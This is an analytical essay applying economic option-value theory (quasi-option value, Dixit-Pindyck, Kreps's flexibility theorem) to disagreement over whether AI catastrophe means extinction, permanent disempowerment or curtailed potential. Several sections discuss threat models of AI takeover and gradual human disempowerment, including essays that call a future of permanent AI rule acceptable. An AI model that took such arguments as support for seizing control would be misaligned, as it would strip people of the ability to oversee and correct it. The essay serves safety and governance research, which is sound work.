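# Option value and reversibility as a guide under uncertainty about what counts as AI catastrophe

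## The three meanings of AI catastrophe and the argument for deciding later

Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices available. Someone who rents in an unfamiliar town before buying a house is paying for time to find out which street suits them. In debates about advanced AI, people cannot agree on what a catastrophe would be. The idea of option value therefore supports avoiding irreversible steps (actions that nobody can undo later, or only with extreme difficulty) and leaving the largest decisions to people who will know more.

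People who worry about AI disagree about what would count as a catastrophe. Some fear that every human will die, some that people will survive but permanently lose control of their civilisation, and some that civilisation will settle into a form far worse than it could have reached. Which meaning people choose affects the odds they give. The online essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, and the chance of AI leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps 8%. But it attributes most of the value at risk to something other than extinction.

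### Three definitions

The usual umbrella term is existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) applies it both to the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and to any outcome in which that life survives but falls permanently and drastically short of the future it could have had. Much of the later literature starts from this definition, which covers outcomes that have little in common beyond their permanence.

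Extinction is harder to define than it seems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) finds two faults with definitions of that kind. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only a premature end can be a catastrophe. Second, if beings with comparable intelligence and capacity for feeling replaced *Homo sapiens*, the change need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, attributes the difficulty to the word itself, because what people mean by humanity depends partly on what they value about it. A workable compromise is to define extinction as the death of all humans with no successors they would recognise as theirs. Under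 this definition, much-altered descendants would count as humanity's survival, but machines that killed their makers almost certainly would not.

Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide how civilisation goes. Sienicki and Sienicki note that this could happen amid material prosperity. They also set a fairly high bar, since people can delegate a great deal to machines and still have effective decision rights, the option of replacing the machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Carlsmith (2022) treats the loss as collective in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Humans could be disempowered whether one AI system dominates or many compete, just as chimpanzees are powerless today even though no single human rules the world. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slow route that need not begin with a seizure of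 power: states and economies have always relied on people's work, which gave people some influence over them, and that influence weakens as AI takes over the work.

Curtailed potential means that civilisation continues but stays on a course far worse than one it could have reached. The phrase comes from a 2002 paper in which Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in the forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). One of his later examples is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the philosopher William MacAskill treats the value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is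 if we do. He thinks more is at stake in the quality of the future than in survival.

How much worse is "far worse"? Greaves offers a way of making this exact. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C[V] is its expected value if C happens, and E_X[V] is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α has to be large, and Greaves would accept either 90% or 50%. A catastrophe is therefore anything that destroys most of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy.

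### One comfortable future

In one hypothetical future, AI systems run the economy, the courts, the laboratories and the armies. People live long, pleasant lives and the AIs treat them kindly, but no vote, strike or rebellion could ever end the arrangement.

Humanity survives in this future, so it is not extinction. It is permanent disempowerment by definition, however comfortable people are. Whether it is also curtailed potential depends on what the AIs do with the rest of the universe and on how one values the result. Suppose, for illustration, that an open future is worth 100 in expectation, extinction is worth 0 and this future is worth 20. The loss is 80, which is a catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. Somebody who cares a lot about human comfort, or about the lives of the AIs, might value this future at 70, and then it is not a catastrophe at either threshold.

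People do split this way over similar futures. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues for worrying less, because the median person today has no influence over the economy, technology or culture, and almost none over government, yet is reasonably happy. It suggests that such a person has little reason to care whether the bureaucrats and bankers are human. The essay adds that even a billionth of the stars in the observable universe would be hundreds of galaxies' worth, enough for trillions of people to live in abundance.

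Nesov, in the forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, expects a similar outcome and regards it as an enormous loss. Humans would live well on a tiny share of the available resources while AIs took nearly everything else, and no human mind could ever grow to match the strongest of them. Nesov also counts only about 4 billion galaxies within reach, which would cut a one-billionth share to four. Four galaxies would still be plenty for comfort, but the two essays disagree about whether comfort is enough. A commenter on another forum post, *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, finds a world acceptable in which humans receive less than 1% of income but live well, and considers one in which AIs keep them poor and oppressed much worse. The commenter complains that the word "disempowerment" covers both.

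### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about value

Factual uncertainty is about what will happen, while evaluative uncertainty is about whether it would be a catastrophe. Rozendal (2019) offers a test for telling them apart in a philosophy master's thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*: evaluative uncertainty (Rozendal says "moral") is whatever would remain if we knew all the morally relevant facts.

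In a thought experiment from Greaves, the uncertainty is purely factual. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, life becomes grim for nearly everyone, and a resistance forms, hoping to overthrow it. Only the inner circle knows that AI technology has made the regime permanent. The people living under it are sure that it is terrible but don't know whether it will last. In the comfortable future under AI rule, by contrast, the inhabitants could know all the facts, including that their situation was permanent, and still disagree about whether something terrible had happened to them.

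Most disputes mix the two. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that people with too little power might be unable even to secure their own subsistence, and the more cheerful essay concedes that humans could end up with nothing if a single AI came to dominate. Whether these things would happen is a question of fact, and evidence about how AI systems behave bears on it directly. It is much less clear what evidence would show whether a humanity that is well cared for but has no say in its future has lost something important. Carlsmith treats the step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe as a separate premise, which a reader can accept or reject after granting all the earlier ones.

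Bostrom illustrates the gap with a genie. Suppose a fully reliable genie offers humanity any future people wish for, and everyone agrees on the wish. One serious risk remains, that they choose a future that seems the best possible at the time but is dismally flawed.

The problem also applies to extinction, which can be defined in almost purely descriptive terms but whose badness is disputed. On a view that adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, an early end to humanity is an immense loss. Greaves points out that the answer is less clear on a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of existing people but not of people who might be brought into existence. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering are also less likely to count extinction as bad, and some people think it would be a net gain because of what humans do to other animals. The formula above uses extinction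 as its yardstick, so it picks out very bad events only if extinction is very bad.

Bostrom argues that if we are unsure whether an event would be bad, but sure that it would not be good, we already have a reason to prevent it. His example is a loss of biodiversity that harms no person or animal. The comfortable future needs a different argument, because some people think it would be good. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* ends by ranking something like this future above nearly every other realistic prospect.

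### The argument for deciding later

Bostrom supplies one in the next part of the same paper. We may not know in any detail what would count as a great success for humanity, and may not yet be able to imagine it. If so, he argues, there is great option value in protecting, and if possible strengthening, "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". The best available plan is then to ensure that humanity later has great powers and is inclined to use them wisely, which requires preventing any existential catastrophe in the meantime.

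Bostrom argues for protecting humanity's future ability to choose well. Some kinds of progress add to that ability, such as progress in knowledge and in coordination between countries, so he does not recommend that everyone stand still. The paper compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If the rocket burns just enough fuel to hover, it will crash when the fuel runs out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

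Rozendal reconstructs the reasoning as follows. Because we are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise what is valuable and be guided by it. Preventing extinction preserves that ability, so it has great option value.

Nearly all the weight rests on the "if" sentence. Uncertainty alone does not make an option worth keeping, and Rozendal names two further conditions: losing the option must be irreversible, or at least costly to reverse, and somebody must be able to choose later with better information. Waiting also has a price. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

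1. We are deeply uncertain what counts as a catastrophe.
2. We can learn more about it before we have to choose.
3. Some of the steps now open to us are ones that nobody could undo.
4. Later decision-makers, meaning the people or AI systems who would hold the options we preserve, will choose at least as well as we would.
5. Delay costs less than it gains.

Therefore we should avoid irreversible steps for now and leave the choice to later decision-makers.

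The argument needs all of these premises. If we already knew what counted as a catastrophe, we could act on that knowledge. If we could learn nothing more, our successors would face the same choice with the same information. Rozendal notes that every known theory of how to value populations of different sizes has consequences that many ethicists reject, and does not expect the question to be settled soon. If we could undo every step, we could try things and correct them, so there would be no reason to hold back. If later decision-makers were less wise or less well-meaning than we are, we would be leaving an important choice to the wrong people. And if delay did more harm than better judgement could make up for, waiting would be a mistake even if the other premises held. Rozendal adds that doing nothing is also an option with consequences, and should not be treated as the safe default.

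The premises are also independent. Someone can be convinced that we do not understand what is valuable and still reject the conclusion, because they expect worse people to control the future or think too many people will die while we wait.

### The narrow and the broad version

The narrow version of the argument concerns only extinction. MacAskill wrote in 2014, in a passage that Rozendal quotes, that as long as we exist, we can always let ourselves go extinct later. Extinction, however, cannot be reversed. The argument does not assume that the future will be good, so even a pessimist about the future can see some force in it. Rozendal nevertheless concludes that the option has little value, because people wise and capable enough to use it would rarely need to.

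In the comfortable future, everyone is alive, but the AIs decide whether humanity continues, so people no longer have the option MacAskill describes. The narrow version does not account for this loss. If the reason for preventing extinction is that the dead cannot choose, it also applies to living people who cannot choose.

The broad version is therefore to avoid every lock-in, meaning any state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. A handover, which gives AI systems lasting control over the decisions that shape civilisation, would normally be a lock-in. So would a human dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to remove. Forethought's *Better Futures* has a section on keeping options open, and the measures it lists have little to do with extinction as such. They include preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives, governing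 the settlement of space, making commitments explicitly temporary, and slowing the period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

The broad version fits Bostrom's passage better, since Bostrom asks us to prevent any existential catastrophe and not only extinction. It is also harder to apply, because a flawed future counts as a catastrophe only by some standard of value, and we are supposed to be unsure about that standard. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* reports Daniel Dewey's suggestion to define existential risk as a reduction in the number of options available. Then nobody has to say which futures are good. But the definition no longer explains why losing options is bad, and some losses look harmless or even good, such as the lock-in created by a constitution that made slavery impossible forever.

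The two versions can also lead to opposite recommendations. Suppose the surest way to prevent extinction were a world authority that could watch everyone and stop anyone from building a dangerous technology. The narrow version supports creating one. But Bostrom accepts that, without adequate safeguards, such an authority would bring a serious risk of permanent repression, which is one of the outcomes to avoid on the broad version.

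## How the value of waiting is calculated

The argument for deciding later depends on the assumption that better judgement will be worth more than what is lost by waiting. In the 1970s, economists studying forests and wild land found a way to check that assumption. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that when planners cannot yet estimate a project's environmental costs well, the uncertainty itself can lower the project's net benefits, so they should generally hold back some of the development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined the choice between keeping public forests around Paris and destroying them for a ring road.

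Both papers identify the same flaw in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Planners who do not know what a forest will be worth usually use its expected value, the probability-weighted average of its possible values, and approve the road if the total is positive. That is reasonable if they cannot postpone the decision. But planners who wait may find out what the forest is worth, and can then build the road only if the forest is worth little. Felling the trees today removes that option. So if a step is irreversible and we expect to learn more about it, a positive expected value is not enough reason to take it now. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with expected ones make irreversible decisions too often.

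The result does not depend on risk aversion. A risk-averse person would turn down an even bet to win or lose $100, but the planners in these models would be indifferent to it. They gain from waiting because the average outcome is better when they can avoid some of the bad ones. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a short proof, which relies on this inequality:

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

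Here A is what developing a piece of land will turn out to be worth, B is what preserving it will turn out to be worth, and E is the expected value. The left side is the average result for someone who learns both values before choosing the larger. The right side is the average result for someone who must choose knowing only the averages. The left side is never smaller, and it is larger whenever learning the values could change the choice.

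Fisher and Hanemann apply this to a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and immune to several major virus diseases, so breeders might use it to make corn cheaper, provided nobody develops the land first. In their partly hypothetical figures, preserving the land has only a 25% chance of bringing any such benefit. The expected future benefits of developing it are $3.1 billion, against less than $0.8 billion for preserving it. Keeping the choice open is still worth $328 million, so development should go ahead now only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

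An irreversible step can still be the right one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's point from their original paper that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and that planners should then weigh the remaining benefits against the costs in the usual way.

### Traeger's two-period model

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) explains the reasoning with a two-period model. In the first period, a decision-maker either takes an irreversible step or waits. A decision-maker who waits can still take the step in the second period, when the uncertainty is gone.

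Taking the step at once has a single value, because it leaves nothing to decide later. The value of holding off depends on what the decision-maker expects from the second period. They may expect to know the answer by then and to choose accordingly. They may expect to be free to act but to know no more than they do today. Or they may believe that the choice is now or never, so that holding off today means giving the step up for good. With words in place of Traeger's letters, the values are:

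Now = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1,1)]

Learn = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0,0), u₂(0,1)}]

Postpone = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0,0)], E[u₂(0,1)]}

Never = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0,0)]

The value of the first period is u₁, and the uncertain value of the second is u₂. A 1 in the brackets means the decision-maker has taken the step by that period, and a 0 means they have not. So u₂(0,1) is the second-period value of waiting in the first period and acting in the second. Learn and Postpone contain the same terms, but the decision-maker chooses after the news in Learn and before it in Postpone.

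Three differences between these values then do all the work:

Quasi-option value = Learn − Postpone

Simple option value = Postpone − Never

Net present value = Now − Never

Quasi-option value is what the expected learning is worth to somebody who has held off. Simple option value is what it is worth to be able to act later even if nothing new turns up. Neither can be negative, since a decision-maker in this model can always ignore the news or decline to act. The net present value is the figure that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis produces. Traeger's rule is to act now only if

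Net present value > Quasi-option value + Simple option value

If the two sides are equal, the timing makes no difference.

Simple option value is easy to overlook. Someone who postpones a good project loses only what the delay takes away, if they can still carry it out later. Comparing net present value with quasi-option value alone treats postponing the project as refusing it, which makes acting now look better than it is.

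### A handover example

In this example with invented numbers, humanity can irreversibly hand control to AI systems now. People are unsure whether losing control is in itself a catastrophe. The handover is worth +100 if losing control is not a catastrophe and −100 if it is, and people give these possibilities credences, or degrees of belief, of 0.6 and 0.4. Keeping control is worth 0 in the second period, but keeping it through the first period loses c in value, perhaps because cures arrive later.

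Handing over now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. People who wait and learn the answer will hand over in the good case and keep control in the bad one, which yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − c = 60 − c. People who wait and learn nothing will hand over in the second period, because the expected value of doing so is still 20, and they get 20 − c. People who never hand over get −c.

Quasi-option value is therefore (60 − c) − (20 − c) = 40, and simple option value is (20 − c) − (−c) = 20. Net present value is 20 − (−c) = 20 + c, because people who never hand over also bear the delay cost. Handing over now is right only if 20 + c exceeds 60, so waiting is better whenever c is below 40. This threshold is the 0.4 chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the 100 that informed people would avoid losing.

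Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, similarly concludes that a firm should commit to a project only when delaying it costs more than the expected value of the information the firm would gain by waiting.

The example assumes that people's values stay the same while they wait, that whoever chooses in the second period chooses correctly, and that waiting closes off no other options. It also assumes that people will learn the answer whether or not anyone has handed over. Each of these assumptions is open to doubt, and changing any of them would change the numbers.

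Changing the credences, and nothing else, gives the following results.

| Credence that losing control is no catastrophe | Hand over now | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Waiting beats handing over now if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98 | 99 − c | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 90 − c | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 60 − c | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 − c | 50 | 0 | 50 |
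| 0.3 | −40 | 30 − c | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Quasi-option value is highest when people consider the two answers equally likely, and shrinks as they become confident of either. At a credence of 0.99, the news will almost certainly confirm what they already think, so waiting for it isn't worth even a small delay cost. In the bottom row, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis already counts against handing over unless c is above 40. The prospect of learning raises that threshold by 30, to 70.

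Increasing the size of the possible loss raises quasi-option value only up to a point. Suppose the credences are 0.6 and 0.4 again, but the catastrophe would be worth −1,000 instead of −100. Handing over now is then worth −340. Waiting and learning still yields 60 − c, because informed people never suffer the loss. Quasi-option value rises from 40 to 60 and stays at 60 however much worse the catastrophe becomes. Somebody who thinks that losing control would be astronomically bad therefore has an overwhelming reason not to hand over now, but that reason is the terrible expected value of doing so. For this person, learning adds only the chance to accept a handover if it turns out to be harmless.

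Some evidence suggests that these ordinary judgements of value matter more in practice too. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, reports a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues. The study found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than conventional questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The chapter cautions that few such studies exist. Another that it covers, a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, found a much bigger effect. Respondents valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of what they would pay on average for cleaner water.

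### The Dixit–Pindyck option value

Investment theorists separately developed a measure of what waiting is worth. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized it in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, which compares an investment opportunity to a financial option, the right but not the obligation to buy a share at a fixed price.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the idea with a factory that costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a firm that builds the factory today can expect a profit of $300 in present value. If it waits a year and builds only if the price goes up, it can expect $386. Being able to wait is therefore worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, however,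 the firm should build at once, because the revenue it would lose by waiting would be worth more than the chance to back out.

The $86 is a Dixit–Pindyck option value. In Traeger's version, it is the most a decision-maker can get when they may act now or later, with learning, minus the most they can get when they must act now or never:

Dixit–Pindyck option value = max(Now, Learn) − max(Now, Never)

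The same factory has a quasi-option value of roughly $114. This is the gain from learning the new price during a year's wait, which raises the expected value of waiting from about $273 to $386. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the smaller gain from waiting and learning the price rather than building today, which is worth $300.

In the original handover example, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 40 minus the delay cost c, or 0 if c is 40 or more. If the delay cost is 10, the value is 30. If the delay cost is 50, the value is 0, and people should hand over now. Quasi-option value is 40 in both cases because it measures how much people would gain from learning if they did wait. With a delay cost of 50, they should not wait, so they would never get that gain.

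Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the Dixit–Pindyck option value and quasi-option value were equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not, and Traeger worked out the general relationship between them. Either measure leads to the right decision when used properly, but the decision rules differ. A positive Dixit–Pindyck value is enough to show that waiting is best, whereas the decision-maker still has to weigh a positive quasi-option value, together with simple option value, against the net present value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected an economist who had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI by concluding that we should wait just because we would learn something by waiting.

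A Dixit–Pindyck value of zero can mean either that the decision-maker should act now or that they should never act. Traeger uses the sign of the net present value to tell the two cases apart.

Delay can also reduce a project's value, because people give less weight to later benefits. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its net present value is 1. If the decision-maker counts each unit of value in the next period as β units today, simple option value is β and quasi-option value is β/2. Waiting is better if their sum, 1.5β, is greater than 1, so β must be greater than two-thirds. Somebody who gives the next period half the weight of this one should therefore go ahead now.

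The value of waiting can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) modeled a project whose costs and benefits both fluctuate over time. They found that, with reasonable numbers, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

### When waiting is worth nothing

If people will learn nothing by the second period, the quasi-option value in the handover example is zero. Waiting yields 20 − c and handing over now yields 20, so any loss from delay makes waiting worse.

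Learning something by waiting has quasi-option value only if it could change the decision. Imagine that a panel of philosophers will report on whether losing control is a catastrophe, and that their report has a 55% chance of being right whichever answer is true. If they report that it is a catastrophe, people's credence that it is harmless should fall from 60% to about 55%, and they would still hand over control. If the panel reports that it is harmless, they would hand over control with more confidence. The report contains evidence, but its quasi-option value is zero because people would do the same thing after either verdict.

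A panel that is right 80% of the time is more useful. A bad report would lower the credence to about 27%, so people would keep control. Waiting for this panel yields 40 − c, so the quasi-option value is 20, half the value of a perfectly reliable answer. In general, the better the information people expect, the more reason they have to stay flexible. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) points out that this holds even if the news might favour the irreversible step. The prospect of better research on rainforests is a reason to conserve more of them now, even though the research could show that they are worth less than we think.

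The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that waiting can be better if the later decision will be better informed or if the action itself will become more beneficial. Someone might expect a handover in twenty years to be safer because engineers will have built more trustworthy systems, which is a reason to wait even if nobody learns anything about values. In Traeger's model, this expected improvement increases simple option value, and supporting it requires evidence about engineering rather than ethics.

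Waiting also loses its value if people can undo the step freely. Suppose they could hand over control now, learn the answer, and, if it was bad, take control back without losing anything and before any harm occurred. Handing over now would then yield 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, while waiting would still yield 60 − c. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes the same point about firms, that uncertainty does not affect when to make a fully reversible investment.

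Most steps can be undone, but at some loss. If taking back control would mean a loss of k, handing over now yields 60 − 0.4k, because people take back control only if the news is bad. Waiting is better when c, the loss from delay, is less than 0.4k. If k is 25, people should accept a loss of up to 10 from delay. If k is 100, they should accept up to 40, the same as for a permanent handover, because taking back control is then no better than living with the catastrophe. The calculation therefore depends on how much people would lose by reversing a step, and a step can be worth delaying even if somebody could undo it.

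Finally, people need a real choice later. If the choice is now or never, the plain net present value rule is correct, as Pindyck notes. In the handover example, people would then hand over, since 20 is more than −c. Firms face this situation when a patent is about to expire, or when a rival is about to enter a market that has room for only one company. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, cites a related warning from Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions is an option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limit on how much they can lose, and a meaningful decision to make when the time comes. In debates about catastrophe, the credible right is often the condition in doubt. An AI developer that puts off a handover has preserved an option for humanity only if people will still be able to decide when they learn the answer.

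### Partial steps and several decision-makers

The handover in the example is all or nothing, but real societies could hand over gradually, perhaps starting with tax offices and moving on to courts. The original theorem does not cover every gradual choice. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reports that Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for all-or-nothing choices and for cases where benefits rise in proportion to the size of the step. In other cases, expecting to learn more could in principle lead somebody to take a bigger irreversible step now.

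Narain and colleagues discuss a firm that must decide how much machinery to buy before it knows its product's price. It can adjust its workforce afterwards, but not its machinery. If workers can easily do the job of machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines. If they cannot, it buys more, since a firm with too few machines could not take advantage of a high price. Narain and colleagues argue that this second case is not the counterexample it appears to be, because the most flexible position need not be the smallest investment. They conclude that the effect holds widely, and that the two real exceptions they discuss probably matter little in practice.

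*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted class of preferences guarantees extra caution whatever kind of information people expect. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* agrees with Narain and colleagues that the irreversibility effect is more general than most economists recognise, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The calculation therefore firmly supports delaying a complete and permanent handover when delay does little harm and the answer is coming, but it gives weaker support for keeping every partial handover as small as possible.

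The claim that learning cannot make things worse also depends on having a single decision-maker, who can ignore unhelpful news. With several actors, each may respond to the news in ways that harm the others. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) describes situations in which more precise information makes collapse more likely, because people's responses to it bring the collapse about. This happens when a system is barely viable and cannot recover once it fails. Keeping people partly uninformed may allow such a system to survive. If several states or companies are watching for news about whether a handover is safe, the quasi-option value for them as a group could be negative.

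## Keeping options open when values themselves are uncertain

In the handover example, people who waited learned whether losing control is a catastrophe, much as a firm that waits learns next year's widget price. Questions about value rarely get answered like that. People can expect only that they or their successors will come to hold some view, possibly different from today's. The model of waiting has to change to cover this case, and most attempts to change it start from a theorem about menus.

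### Kreps's theorem

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices in which people first pick a menu (a set of options) and later pick one option from it. Someone with fixed and known tastes should judge a menu by its best item, so a restaurant that serves meat and fish is worth no more to a committed meat-eater than one that serves only meat. Yet people often prefer a menu with both to one with only meat or only fish.

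Kreps showed that such preferences can be perfectly orderly. They need to meet two conditions: a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one that it contains, and if adding some dishes to a menu brings no gain, adding them still brings no gain when the menu has other dishes on it as well. Anyone who ranks menus consistently and meets both conditions chooses as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. Their value for a menu A is

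V(A) = Σₛ pₛ × max{Uₛ(a) : a in A}

A menu's value is the average, over possible tastes s, of the value Uₛ(a) of the best option a under each taste, weighted by the probability pₛ of having that taste. As in Fisher and Hanemann's inequality, flexibility has value because the maximum is taken before averaging. But here pₛ is the probability that someone will come to want something, not the probability that it is good.

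The words "as if" matter because the theorem describes a pattern of choices and does not show that anyone ought to choose that way. Kreps later reinterpreted his analysis as a model of unforeseen contingencies, in which people can want flexibility without being able to list what might change their minds. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that we may not yet be able to imagine what a great success for humanity would be. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) then extended Kreps's analysis in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. Their version also allows for people who would sometimes rather limit their own options, which Kreps's first condition rules out.

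### The three definitions as tastes

Suppose people will eventually choose among three futures. Under guardianship, AI systems rule permanently and protect humans from every danger. Under self-rule, humans stay in charge and run somewhat larger risks. Under expansion, huge numbers of happy digital minds spread through the galaxies while humans survive with little influence. People don't yet know whether they will come to see extinction, permanent disempowerment or curtailed potential as the catastrophe to avoid. The probabilities for these three views (0.3, 0.4 and 0.3) and the scores below, out of 100, are invented.

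| Future | Extinction view (0.3) | Disempowerment view (0.4) | Curtailed-potential view (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardianship | 100 | 0 | 20 | 36 |
| Self-rule | 80 | 100 | 40 | 76 |
| Expansion | 70 | 30 | 100 | 63 |

If people had to commit today, they would choose self-rule, which is worth 76. Keeping all three futures open is worth 100, because they will then get the best one by whichever view they come to hold. They should therefore be willing to give up as much as 24 to keep all three open. Most of the gain comes from expansion. Adding expansion to self-rule raises the value to 94, while adding guardianship instead raises it only to 82, because people who hold the extinction view are already fairly content with self-rule. Keeping many similar futures open would add very little.

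*Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* (Gorno and Natenzon, 2018) shows that anyone who never prefers a smaller menu can be read not only as averaging over tastes but also as an extreme pessimist, who values each menu as if the least convenient taste will turn up. With the scores above, such a pessimist would value self-rule alone at 40 and all three futures at 100, so flexibility would be worth 60 to them, rather than the 24 found by averaging. We therefore cannot tell from a general preference for open options whether someone is averaging or assuming the worst.

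The example also gives separate probabilities and scores, but choices between menus cannot reveal them separately. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, calls this the fundamental indeterminacy in Kreps's model. Every menu keeps the same value if we halve the probability of the curtailed-potential view to 0.15 and double its scores, then raise the probability of the disempowerment view to 0.55 and shrink its scores in proportion. Someone who thinks the curtailed-potential view unlikely but enormously important would therefore rank menus the same way as someone who thinks it likely and moderately important.

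This hardly matters for restaurants, but in ethics people disagree about both how likely a view is to be right and how much is at stake if it is. Scoring options from 0 to 100 on every view treats the stakes as equal. An advocate of the curtailed-potential view might object that whole galaxies are at stake and ask for scores in the billions. The average would then favor the option that view prefers, almost regardless of how likely the view is to be right.

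Sadowski shows that choices can separate the two quantities if menus may depend on public events and those events shift the probabilities of the tastes enough. For example, a retailer might sign a contract that allows different orders depending on consumer confidence. It is hard to think of public events that would make people more likely to adopt one definition of catastrophe without also changing how much they thought was at stake.

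### Learning and drift

Kreps's model treats every future taste as authoritative. This is reasonable for dinner, because if you want fish tomorrow, fish will be the better meal for you. A later moral view, however, is not necessarily better than today's. It may be better because of moral learning, which happens when people find out relevant facts, notice a contradiction or hear a stronger argument. Or it may only be different because of value drift, caused by propaganda, fashion or the spread of ideas that are pleasant to believe.

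Value drift is no reason to defer. If you knew that a hypnotist was going to make you enjoy cruelty next year, you would not keep opportunities for cruelty open for your later self. If anything, you would try to close them while you still could.

The distinction can reverse the result of the example. Take somebody who now holds the disempowerment view and expects later decision-makers to hold the three views with the same probabilities as before. If any change of view will be learning, keeping everything open is worth 100 and committing to self-rule is worth 76. If any change will be drift, this person should score the outcomes by their present view. Keeping everything open is then worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 30 = 49, because later decision-makers will often choose guardianship or expansion, while committing to self-rule is worth 100. Let q be the probability that the changes will be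 learning. Keeping everything open is better if

100q + 49(1 − q) > 76q + 100(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 0.68. Before counting any delay cost, this person has to be more than two-thirds sure that their successors will change their minds for good reasons.

Estimating q is difficult. Suppose AI systems have made most decisions for two generations, and polls find that hardly anyone still cares about self-government. People may have learned that comfort was what mattered all along, or they may have got used to what they had. They would call it learning in either case, so asking them would not show which had happened.

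Attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have changed greatly for the better, which seems to offer some encouragement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons not to rely on that record. One is that modern values shaped the people who now judge the past, so they naturally see a trend towards those values as progress. Even if values had drifted at random, people today would seem to see a trend towards their own.

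The trend may also have causes that will not last. Liberal values may have spread because of who industrialised first and who won the major wars. These values may have helped industrial economies grow, an advantage that could vanish once human labour has no economic value. Or trade and the fear of war may have rewarded conformity. In 1890, for example, under intense pressure from the US federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Much past progress also depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which chickens can't do and which developers could design digital minds never to do.

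Even so, the abolition of slavery may well have been learning. But a trend is weak evidence about the next change, so an estimate of q has to be based on how people change their minds: what information they have, who can object, and what happens to those who do.

### What realists and anti-realists can say

Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. For them, learning means getting closer to the truth, and the three definitions are like competing hypotheses. The handover example then works much as before, provided that people become better at ethics and act on what they learn.

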